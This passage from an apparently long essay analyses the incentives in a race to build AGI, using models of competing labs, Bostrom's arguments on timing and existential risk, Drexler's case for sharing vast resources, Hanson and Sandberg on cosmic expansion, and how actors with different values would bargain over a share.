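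In the model, each firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size each firm expects to lose and races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained in a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Tan's model follows the same logic.

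A simplified example, again with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows where such a cutoff comes from. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, each firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, and N equal firms compete. Each firm's expected payoff is then 80/N − 10. With two firms, each expects to gain 30. With eight, each expects to break even, and with ten, each expects to lose 2. A firm that dropped out of the ten-way race would still face the 20 percent risk and would expect to lose 10, so it stays in. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the risk itself rises as more firms compete, which would lower the cutoff.

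In this calculation, doubling the prize moves the cutoff from eight firms to sixteen, but doubling the loss from catastrophe as well leaves it at eight. A larger prize therefore raises the cutoff only if the loss does not grow in proportion. Firms would also enter the race for the smaller prize, but with regret, whereas they enter gladly for the larger one.

A larger prize could still make the race more dangerous by attracting more competitors. It could also attract more money for each firm, which in the model always brings AGI sooner. The extra money reduces the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical market size, because firms put enough of it into safety, but increases the risk if the number is above it. Investors who came to believe in a cosmic prize could therefore make a race between two firms safer and a race among ten more dangerous.

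According to the summary from UChicago Harris, if one firm credibly commits to more safety work, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government-run project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Competing labs go too fast because each wants the prize and because each ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. The economist Li Gan separates these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Gan models three labs passing through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses what share to devote to making its AI more capable.

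A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

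Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the takeoff before a lab would accept it. The required reduction in hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). The formula follows in three steps:

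1. A month's delay postpones a lab's income, which costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff at Gan's discount rate.
2. The delay also worsens the lab's chance of winning the prize, which costs another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.
3. Each lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing one lab removes a third of the danger that slowing all three would. To make up for a loss of 2.75 percent, the reduction per month for the whole industry has to be three times as large, or about 8.3 percent.

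If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, none would lose ground to a rival, and a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction in danger of only 0.25 percent. Competing labs would accept the same delay only for a reduction 33 times as large. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. If speed did not affect who wins the prize but each lab still ignored part of the danger, the period would last 55 months and the chance would be 12 percent.

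Because only the prize's share of the total enters the formula, making the prize and the labs' businesses ten times more valuable changes nothing. Making the prize alone more valuable changes a great deal. Gan varies π while holding the strength of the contest fixed. In the table, those results appear beside the size of the prize relative to B and the loser's share, B/(B + Π), both of which follow from π:

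| Prize compared with the business each lab keeps | Loser's share | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 8% | 49% |
| 3 times | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times | 0.1 | 95% | 81% |

This works like the fall in the loser's share, and its effect also levels off. When the prize is nine times B, the labs spend nothing on their customers and put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research, so an even larger prize could not make them go faster.

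The size of the prize matters in Gan's model because the prize grows while the losers' businesses do not. The belief in cosmic stakes would have the same effect on someone who thinks control of the galaxies would add to the winner's profits, but not on someone who expects every surviving lab's business to grow along with the space economy. Gan also leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes, so nothing in the model corresponds to K. Labs that gave weight to the lives a catastrophe would end would accept a delay more readily than the labs in the model do.

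The numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. When the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. When it is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent. These shares depend on the order of the changes. If the labs first take full account of the danger their own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap in the first case and 20 percent in the second. The calibration fails when the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because shared danger and ordinary impatience alone would then push labs past the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys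 of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, which is below that limit.

More labs make the race faster here too. With the prize at three times B, the risk is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, but the risk falls only from 75 to 57 percent. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge from September 2026, will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

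In the model, immediately publishing every finding would work as well as a common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan notes that in practice labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what labs publish.

### An actor who does not care who wins

For an actor equally happy with any safe winner, s is 1. In the two-option example, this actor would accept no additional danger, however large the prize, because haste changes only who gets it.

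That conclusion depends on the rival being careful. Suppose the developer's AI is safe if the developer takes care and fails with probability d if it hurries, while the rival's AI fails with probability m. An indifferent developer should then hurry if d is less than m/6. If it thinks the rival runs a 30 percent risk, it should accept a risk of up to 5 percent itself to win more often. The size of the prize doesn't affect this limit either. The limit depends on how careless the developer thinks its rival is, and in a tense race that belief may be wrong.

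An indifferent actor may still want AGI sooner. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much is lost by delay if the aim is to create as many good lives as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. He assumed that each star could power computers performing 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which allows only for biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, is still more than 10^13 lives lost per second.

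Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor moving fast. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years, while arriving a year earlier justifies an additional risk of only one in a billion. Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's goal to "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

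Bostrom's two estimates of lives lost differ by a factor of 10^16 but lead to the same advice, because a larger number of lives increases the loss from both delay and extinction. The advice does depend on how the actor values time. For someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year, each year of delay removes about 1 percent of its value, so they would accept almost one percentage point of additional risk to avoid a year's delay. That is about 10 million times the risk that Bostrom's patient utilitarian would take. Two people who believe equally in a cosmic prize, and are equally indifferent to who wins it, can therefore disagree about whether to hurry.

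### The case for haste on behalf of people alive now

A person who gives weight only to people already alive has a stronger reason for speed, because about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will die before a long delay ends. Bostrom noted this exception in 2003 and modeled it in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

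His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 percent.

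These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, waiting usually makes sense when the danger is substantial and safety research is making progress. Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people die meanwhile, and four fifths of them would have benefited from a launch. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay is about eight months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the delays rise to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

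A better life after superintelligence shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Bostrom finds that it hardly matters whether that life is 1,000 or 10,000 times better than today's. Once the future is good enough, the aim is to reach it alive, which means weighing the danger of a failed launch against the danger of dying first. The ceiling of 16.7 percent in the two-option example arises in much the same way. His figure of 1,400 years comes from medicine, so the argument for haste does not need a cosmic prize.

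The age and health of decision-makers matter more. Old and sick people have less time to wait, so on this view they should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people would. An 80-year-old head of state would have a personal reason to accept more danger than most citizens.

Critics object mainly to the assumption that only people alive now count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves out much of this. Another argued that the assumption settles the answer in advance, and others that the model ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The last objection applies directly to a race for the cosmos because, under it, who wins matters again. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the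 position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments do far more for their current citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. If so, the patient utilitarian of 2003 is a poor guide to how a state would behave, even one that took the cosmic prize seriously.

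Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it fully. Researchers could learn most about safety in the first months with the finished system, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage would often be best. A developer with a clear lead could pause alone until a competitor caught up. He adds that in 2026 it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was a few months.

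## Why might vast resources make sharing look cheap?

If a loser could live very well on a small part of the cosmos, belief in a cosmic prize could calm a race by raising s, the loser's share. Eric Drexler (2018), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a similar argument in a London talk and developed it in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler thinks AI could expand resources so much that nearly everyone would prefer sharing to fighting, provided they understand this before the growth begins.

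### From a fixed total to a thousandfold increase

Suppose two sides each hold 1 unit of resources today. If the total stays at 2 units, one side can gain only what the other loses. A side that takes 90 percent has 1.8 units and leaves its rival 0.2.

If the total grows by half, from 2 units to 3, both sides can gain, for example by taking 1.5 each. That growth takes about 12 years at 3.5 percent a year, which Drexler gives as the world's typical growth rate. One side's greed is still dangerous to the other, because if one takes 90 percent, the other gets 0.3 units, far less than it has now.

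If the total grows a thousandfold, to 2,000 units, a side that takes 90 percent leaves the other with 200 units, 200 times what it has today. Growth that large would take about 200 years at 3.5 percent a year, so no government plans for it. Drexler expects AI to bring growth on this scale within the period decision-makers plan for.

In the talk, he described a world where poverty ends but everyone keeps their rank. Billionaires build starships, and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. The essay adds that information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, should become more important, and that this also weakens the incentive to fight.

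Drexler also argued that "greed brings risk", because trying to grab nearly all the resources creates a conflict that a fair offer would not. When the extra gain is small, even a modest risk outweighs it, so a side does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

### The gap that does not shrink

Drexler measures the value of resources with a logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. With base-10 logarithms, a side's utility is 0 if it has 1 unit of resources, 1 if it has 10 and 3 if it has 1,000.

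Logarithmic utility alone does not make greed less attractive as the total grows. The gap in utility between getting 90 percent and getting half is log10(0.9/0.5), or about 0.26, whether the total is 3 units or 10^20. Drexler concedes this in a footnote, using the example of someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. Under logarithmic utility, the choice between staying at $100,000 and moving up to $200,000 matters as much to that person as the choice between $100 million and $200 million, but Drexler expects most people to care far more about the first. He concludes that people judge outcomes from their present position, from which $100 million and $200 million both look life-changing.

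This is a claim about psychology, and the essay supports it only with the example. It also requires people to face the whole expansion as a single decision, as the footnote says. The total might instead grow to 10^20 units in about 65 doublings, with the sides contesting each doubling separately and measuring from what they held just before it. At every step, a side would then accept up to a 46 percent chance of losing its half of the new doubling to take 90 percent of the total. A race that one actor wins outright within a few years is close to Drexler's single decision, but a gradual build-out of industry across the solar system might not be.

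### What a side would risk for the larger part

Caution can grow even if the gap stays the same, because a failed gamble throws away more. Suppose a side is sure of half the new total but can gamble for 90 percent, and that failure returns it to the 1 unit it has today. If the total is T, the highest chance of failure it should accept is

1 − log10(0.5T) / log10(0.9T).

| New total (units) | Utility of half | Utility of 90 percent | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
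|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 59.2% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 8.6% |
| 10^20 | 19.70 | 19.95 | 1.3% |

Most of the decline in the limit happens well before resources reach a cosmic scale. If 1 unit is half of humanity's present energy use, 10^20 units is the output of about 2.6 million Suns, a tiny part of our own galaxy. Raising the total to the output of 10^20 stars like the Sun would lower the limit only from 1.3 to 0.8 percent. A side that expects thousandfold growth close to home therefore already has most of the reason for caution that it would have if it expected to gain the resources of other galaxies.

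The table assumes a mild failure, but a disaster caused by AI could leave a side with much less than it has today. If failure left it with a thousandth of a unit, the limit would fall from 8.6 to 4.3 percent for a total of 1,000 units, and from 1.3 to 1.1 percent for 10^20. However, the logarithm is not a believable guide near zero. It gives having nothing a utility of minus infinity, so a side that followed the formula strictly would refuse any risk of total ruin, and no real government or company behaves like that.

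### The first slice matters most

If utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, then a billionth of 10^20 units, which is 10^11 units, has a utility of 11. Having all 10^20 units has a utility of 20. The first billionth therefore adds more utility than all the rest, which adds 9.

This lets us calculate how much a loser would have to receive for a race to become safer. The table below uses the example of the developer who could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by hurrying. It assumes that a disaster leaves everyone with 1 unit and that the winner keeps whatever the loser does not receive.

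| What the loser receives | Loser's utility | Loser's share (s) | Highest acceptable risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its present 1 unit | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| A billionth of the total | 11 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| A millionth | 14 | 0.70 | 3.4% |
| 1 percent | 18 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| 10 percent | 19 | 0.95 | 0.5% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can choose complete safety once the loser's payoff reaches 0.7 of the winner's. With logarithmic utility, the loser needs a millionth of the resources to reach that payoff. In Tan's model, the example with a disaster cost of 100 requires the loser's payoff to be about 0.95 of the winner's, which takes about a tenth of the resources.

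Being shut out stays terrible, however large the total becomes. A side left with 1 unit has a utility of 0 while its rival has 20. Even a small doubt about receiving anything therefore has a large effect. Suppose a side has a promise of half of 10^20 units but thinks there is some chance that it will get nothing new. The highest risk it would accept in a gamble for 90 percent rises almost one for one with that doubt:

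- With no doubt, it accepts a 1.3 percent chance of failure.
- With a 1 percent chance of getting nothing, it accepts 2.3 percent.
- With a 10 percent chance, it accepts 11.2 percent.
- With a 50 percent chance, it accepts 50.6 percent.

On this view, actors race much more from fear of getting nothing than from a wish to get everything. The same fear underlies the warning about reckless officials that Rendall and colleagues quote. An offer of a secure share would address that fear if the officials believed the winner would keep its word. The offer would matter less to an actor with linear values, for whom twice the resources are always worth twice as much, or to one that cares mainly about status or safety from a stronger neighbor.

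### Agreeing before anyone has won

In their chapter on policy for superintelligent AI, Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their politics, and several of their answers favor sharing.

One reason to share the benefits of AGI is that everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be endangered by someone else's project, so fairness requires that she also receive part of the benefit if it goes well. Bostrom and his co-authors generalize this into a principle that policy should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. Compensation afterwards would be impossible in the worst case, because the victims would be dead. Bostrom and his co-authors present this as a reason only for actors who give some weight to fairness.

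Uncertainty about who will win also gives selfish actors a reason to share. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or where, and most people value extra wealth less the more they have, so most would benefit from a kind of insurance in which the winner shares part of the gains. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that the same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

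Private insurance, such as owning a little of everything, would not be enough. Some of the most important projects may be secret or closed to outsiders, and the change could come too fast for anyone to move their money in time. A rival who invested everything in the right technology could also overtake even a perfectly diversified investor. Today's rich and powerful could therefore lose their position, which gives them a reason to want sharing as insurance.

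In the logarithmic example, this reason to share can be very strong, but it weakens quickly as a side becomes more confident of winning. Suppose a side will either win all 10^20 units or be left with 1. If it thinks its chance of winning is 50 percent, its expected utility is 10, so it should trade that chance for any guaranteed share larger than a ten-billionth of the total. At a 90 percent chance, it should hold out for 1 percent of the total, and at 99 percent, for 63 percent. A side certain of victory would gain nothing by sharing, so an agreement is easiest to reach while the race is still open.

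Drexler also thinks the work has to start early. In 2018 he said growth on this scale was outside the range of ideas policymakers took seriously. He suggested that experts from different countries draft agreements in unofficial talks, known as track two diplomacy, so that governments would have something to adopt once events discredited their existing plans. He thought policies built around fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd.

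Sharing looks cheap when resources are vast because a small fraction of them could make everyone well off. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about $6 quadrillion a year, 5 percent of it would give every person $40,000 a year. That growth would take about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. For such a state, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1 percent could matter more than the difference between 0.1 and 10 percent, whereas for a poor state it would hardly matter because 0.1 percent would achieve little.

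They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. With resources this abundant, they think reducing the chance that the winner gives nothing matters more than increasing the average amount winners would give. With 10^20 units and logarithmic utility, giving away 0.1 percent lowers the winner's utility by about 0.0004 and raises the loser's from 0 to 17. A winner would make that gift even if it cared about the loser only one forty-thousandth as much as about itself.

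A winner that did not care about others at all would still give nothing, however rich it became. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate this with a planner who decides whether to allow factory farming. If the planner cares even slightly about animals, it will act against the practice once it is rich enough, but if it does not care at all, it never will. Their argument also covers only wishes that others oppose because of the resources required. A winner that objected to its rival's way of life itself might refuse even a gift that used almost none of its resources.

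### What an uncoordinated rush could waste

Sharing may also preserve more of the resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how settlers would behave if nobody enforced property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each went to whoever arrived first. He wanted to know whether alien settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking as empty as it does.

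In the model, settlers reach a star, build up industry and launch probes to other stars. A colony that waits longer can launch more probes, but they arrive later. Suppose two of a colony's probes succeed on average. A rival colony could launch a little sooner, with fewer probes, and still average more than one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and take the next unclaimed stars. This continues until each colony at the front launches so early that, on average, just one of its probes founds a new colony. If only one probe in a million survived the journey, each colony would have to build a million to replace itself.

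Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonies that fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilizations. *Against the Empire* (2008) adds that if the settlers were rival empires, military spending would use up still more resources, and an expanding front of industry would surround a largely exhausted region.

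It is unclear how much of the total would be lost, and Hanson does not estimate it. In his account, the fastest settlers would leave behind most starlight and most of the mass of stars, which take too long to exploit to help anyone at the front, and a slower wave might use what they left. His model leaves out property rights and coordination among colonies, so it describes what competition would produce without an agreement.

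Anders Sandberg is more doubtful that a race would waste much. Hanson's result needs many generations of colonies, because competition has to weed out the slower ones. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that probes sent straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations. Extra energy also adds less and less speed. With perfect engines, a civilization that turned half of its mass into energy to launch the other half would reach 87 percent of the speed of light. Using 90 percent of its mass as fuel would raise that only to 99.5 percent. At such speeds, collisions with dust and gas also limit how fast probes can go. Sandberg concludes that the resources used to gain speed would be very small compared with those the probes could reach.

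He allows an exception for rivals that have both reached the top speed. Neither can go faster, but each can send more probes to raise the chance that one of its own arrives first, and this could consume any amount of resources. In a standard economic model of contests, if two equal sides win territory in proportion to what they spend, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it. The waste therefore depends largely on whether extra spending still wins extra territory once the probes are close to their top speed, and nobody knows whether it would.

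Sandberg's calculations also weaken the case for launching early. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at 99.1 percent of the speed of light could leave a million years after one travelling at 99 percent and still arrive first at a target a billion light-years away. Rivals should therefore wait until their technology has stopped improving. But waiting favors the stronger side, which can then send a faster probe to every target and leave the weaker side with nothing. The weaker side's best hope may be a secret early launch, so it has the most to gain from an agreement that guarantees it a share.

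Any such agreement would have to come before the settlers leave, because nobody can enforce rules over those distances. Sandberg warns that under bad rules, or none, settlers could still burn resources too early. He estimates that this could reduce what they achieve by a factor of as much as 10^30, because computers would need much less energy for each operation in the far future, when the universe is colder.

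An actor with logarithmic utility has little reason to care about ordinary waste. Losing half of 10^20 units lowers its utility from 20 to 19.7, in base-10 logarithms, and only a loss on the scale of Sandberg's 10^30 would change its view. An actor with linear values has much less reason to accept a small share, but it cares a lot about waste. If a contest would destroy nothing, this actor values an even chance of winning everything as much as a guaranteed half. If the contest would destroy half the prize, that chance is worth only a quarter of the whole, so the actor would prefer any guaranteed share above 25 percent.

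## Who would not be content with a share?

The case for sharing the cosmos assumes that extra resources matter less to people the more they already have. With the logarithmic utility in Drexler's calculation, 1 percent of the resources brings 90 percent of the value of having them all, but with linear utility it brings only 1 percent. Some people might even prefer an empty universe to one where they hold a small share and a rival holds the larger part.

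### Five kinds of actor

The table shows what a share would be worth to five kinds of actor, as a percentage of the value of controlling everything. Disaster counts as zero. The last column gives the highest risk of disaster that the developer in the earlier example would accept to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by hurrying, if the loser received 1 percent and the winner kept the rest. The numbers are illustrative, and the paragraphs below explain the assumption behind each row.

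| Actor | Value of 1 percent | Value of 50 percent | Highest acceptable risk if the loser gets 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort-seeker | 90% | 98.5% | 1% |
| Person with linear values | 1% | 50% | 16.4% |
| Believer who abhors the rival | −48.5% | 25% | 37% |
| Status-seeker | −98% | 0% | Anything short of certainty |
| State that fears a stronger neighbor | 45% | 98.5% | 7% |

The comfort-seeker wants a long, safe and pleasant life, and has logarithmic utility with a future total of 10^20 units. If 10^20 stars are within reach, 1 percent of them is about 125 million stars for every person alive. Some selfish wants could still exceed this share. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can support only a limited amount of computation. A small share therefore limits how far people could enhance their own minds and how long they could last after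 the stars burn out.

A total utilitarian, who wants as many good lives as possible, has linear values. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) counts 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so on a linear view an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. On this view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, because the gamble is worth about 200,000 galaxies on average. MacAskill adds that someone can value outcomes this way and still refuse such gambles on principle.

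Some people who think value has a ceiling would behave almost the same way. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and alien civilizations already supply most of the value, then humanity can add only a little, and each additional unit of resources it uses well is worth nearly as much as the last. Suppose the rest of the universe already uses well a hundred times the resources that humanity could ever reach. Even with logarithmic utility, half of the reachable resources would then bring only 50.1 percent of the possible gain.

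The believer thinks that a rival's rule would be worse than an empty universe. The table assumes that each galaxy the rival controls is half as bad as one of the believer's own is good. The believer then needs more than a third of the cosmos for a division to be better than an empty universe. If each of the rival's galaxies is as bad as one of the believer's own is good, an even split is worth zero, and the believer has no reason to prefer it to disaster.

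The table measures value for the status-seeker as their own share minus the rival's. The size of the cosmos doesn't affect the result, so abundance does not help. A person who cared only about rank would consider a tie no better than a disaster, which few real people would. If the same person cared equally about comfort, and any share provided it, their values would be linear, with 1 percent of the cosmos worth 1 percent as much as all of it and half worth half as much.

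Low rank can also offend people who are not chasing status. A LessWrong essay from July 2026, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, objects to a scenario in which wealth from before AGI becomes permanent ownership of galaxies. The scenario's underclass would be rich by 2026 standards, but the essay treats a permanent underclass as unacceptable.

The fearful state wants little but doubts that it could keep even a small share. In the table, it has an even chance of keeping 1 percent beside a stronger neighbor. If it were sure of keeping that share, it would accept only a 1 percent risk of disaster, like the comfort-seeker. If its chance were one in ten, it would accept a 14.3 percent risk. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) quotes a conversation that illustrates this fear. The philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West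 Point, the US Army's academy, whether the government might block very advanced AI because of its dangers. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

A trusted promise of an equal split would remove the reason to hurry for all five actors, as it does for the rivals in Tan's model, but the winner has to be willing to make it. By giving away half, a comfort-seeker loses 1.5 percent of the value of winning, while a person with linear values loses 50 percent.

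### Why unselfish people may be the hardest to satisfy

One person can use only so much food, space and company, but there is no natural limit to how many other lives they can want to go well. A developer who wanted a private paradise might give up the race for 1 percent of the cosmos, but one who wanted to fill the universe with happy people would turn down the same offer out of concern for others.

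Wealth may strengthen this tendency. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that as people grow richer, they spend each additional dollar on whichever want has the slowest diminishing returns. Someone who looks easy to satisfy today could turn out to have linear values once their other wants are nearly satisfied. They conclude that the timing of a bargain matters, because people who are still short of ordinary goods might get most of what they want from a small share, but might not once they are very rich.

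Wants that fade slowly are not always altruistic, however. Some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Giving by today's rich does not suggest that altruism takes over once other wants are met. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that.

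People with linear values can also differ in how they feel about a rival's victory. Bostrom's patient utilitarian accepts almost no risk to go faster, on the assumption that any safe civilization would fill the galaxies with good lives. MacAskill is less confident, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. If so, even a universe full of free and happy beings could fall far short of what was possible, and a rival's victory would be worth little unless the rival came to share one's idea of the good.

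MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5 to 10 percent as good as it could be. A utilitarian who valued a rival's victory at 10 percent of their own would accept a risk of up to 14.1 percent in the example with the hurrying developer. Two utilitarians with the same goal can therefore be at opposite ends of the scale, depending on whether they expect other people's values to converge with theirs.

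MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that someone who would not be content with a share should therefore seek power. If values never converge, someone with a billionth of the world's power could increase it a hundredfold and raise the value of the future by less than a millionth of what total control would bring. If values can converge, the same effort could do more good by other means. They make an exception for people who can multiply their power enormously, and a developer who expects AGI to settle who controls the cosmos would believe it qualifies.

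### How common are linear values?

The best evidence on whether people's wants have a limit concerns money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 percent of the countries, most people would have been content with $10 million or less. The highest option was $100 billion, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article on the same survey from CUSP, a British research center on sustainable prosperity. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents chose that amount.

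Between 8 and 39 percent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get. They tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. These values may well be more common among leaders of governments and AI companies than in the general population, though the survey did not test this. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that few people in China had unlimited wants, but that finding is also about the public, not the country's leaders.

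Some economists replied that older research shows human wants are insatiable, citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American data from 1975 to 1991. A larger problem here is that Bain and Bongiorno asked about people's own ideal lives. A total utilitarian might answer $1 million and still want every galaxy for other people.

*The Long-Term Future*, an attitude survey posted on a forum for effective altruists, is more relevant. It asked people to compare a larger civilization with a smaller one. Of 403 respondents, 125 were indifferent and 74 strongly preferred the smaller, although a total utilitarian would choose the larger if the lives in both were equally good. But many of the 74 mentioned scarce resources or crowding, even though the survey told them to assume that there would be no overpopulation or shortage. One reader also complained that other questions in the survey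 encouraged people to agree.

These surveys measure the public, but a race to AGI depends on what a small number of developers and officials want. Company leaders' public statements are indirect evidence of this at best, because talk about the future also attracts staff and investors. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that values on a cosmic scale are very unusual today and most common among altruists, but they expect these values to spread as people become richer and use AI to think through their goals. They roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, about ten in 1,000 of those with linear values will be. If so, most of the people who were hard to satisfy would want the galaxies for something other than the general good.

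### What people with different values can trade

A person with linear values will reject a tiny share but may accept one close to their chance of winning. Suppose one side has a 60 percent chance of winning, its rival has 40 percent, and racing brings a 10 percent risk of disaster. If both have linear values, the race is worth 54 percent of the cosmos to the stronger side and 36 percent to the weaker. Both would prefer any division that gives them more than that, which leaves 10 percent to bargain over.

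Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that two states with perfect information should always prefer to settle, on terms that roughly match their odds of winning, rather than fight. Such a settlement reflects power, not fairness, which Tomasik regrets but sees no way around.

Tomasik also identifies actors who would not be content with a share. If the value someone gets from resources grows with the square of the amount, an even chance of everything is worth twice as much to them as a guaranteed half. They would prefer a guaranteed share to that gamble only if it were more than about 71 percent, and two people cannot both have that much. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

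When people care about different things, trade can do better than an even compromise. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties disagree about morality. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

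Such deals can work even between opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to the charity Oxfam instead. The trade can be worthwhile even if each thinks their own campaign spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then values the two gifts together at $500 for their own side, so a dollar to Oxfam needs to do only a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

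Tomasik applies the idea to a race for AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. If the sides are evenly matched and the winner gets 100 while the loser gets 0, each side's expected value is 50. They could instead agree to remove the 60 percent of suffering animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this at about 60.

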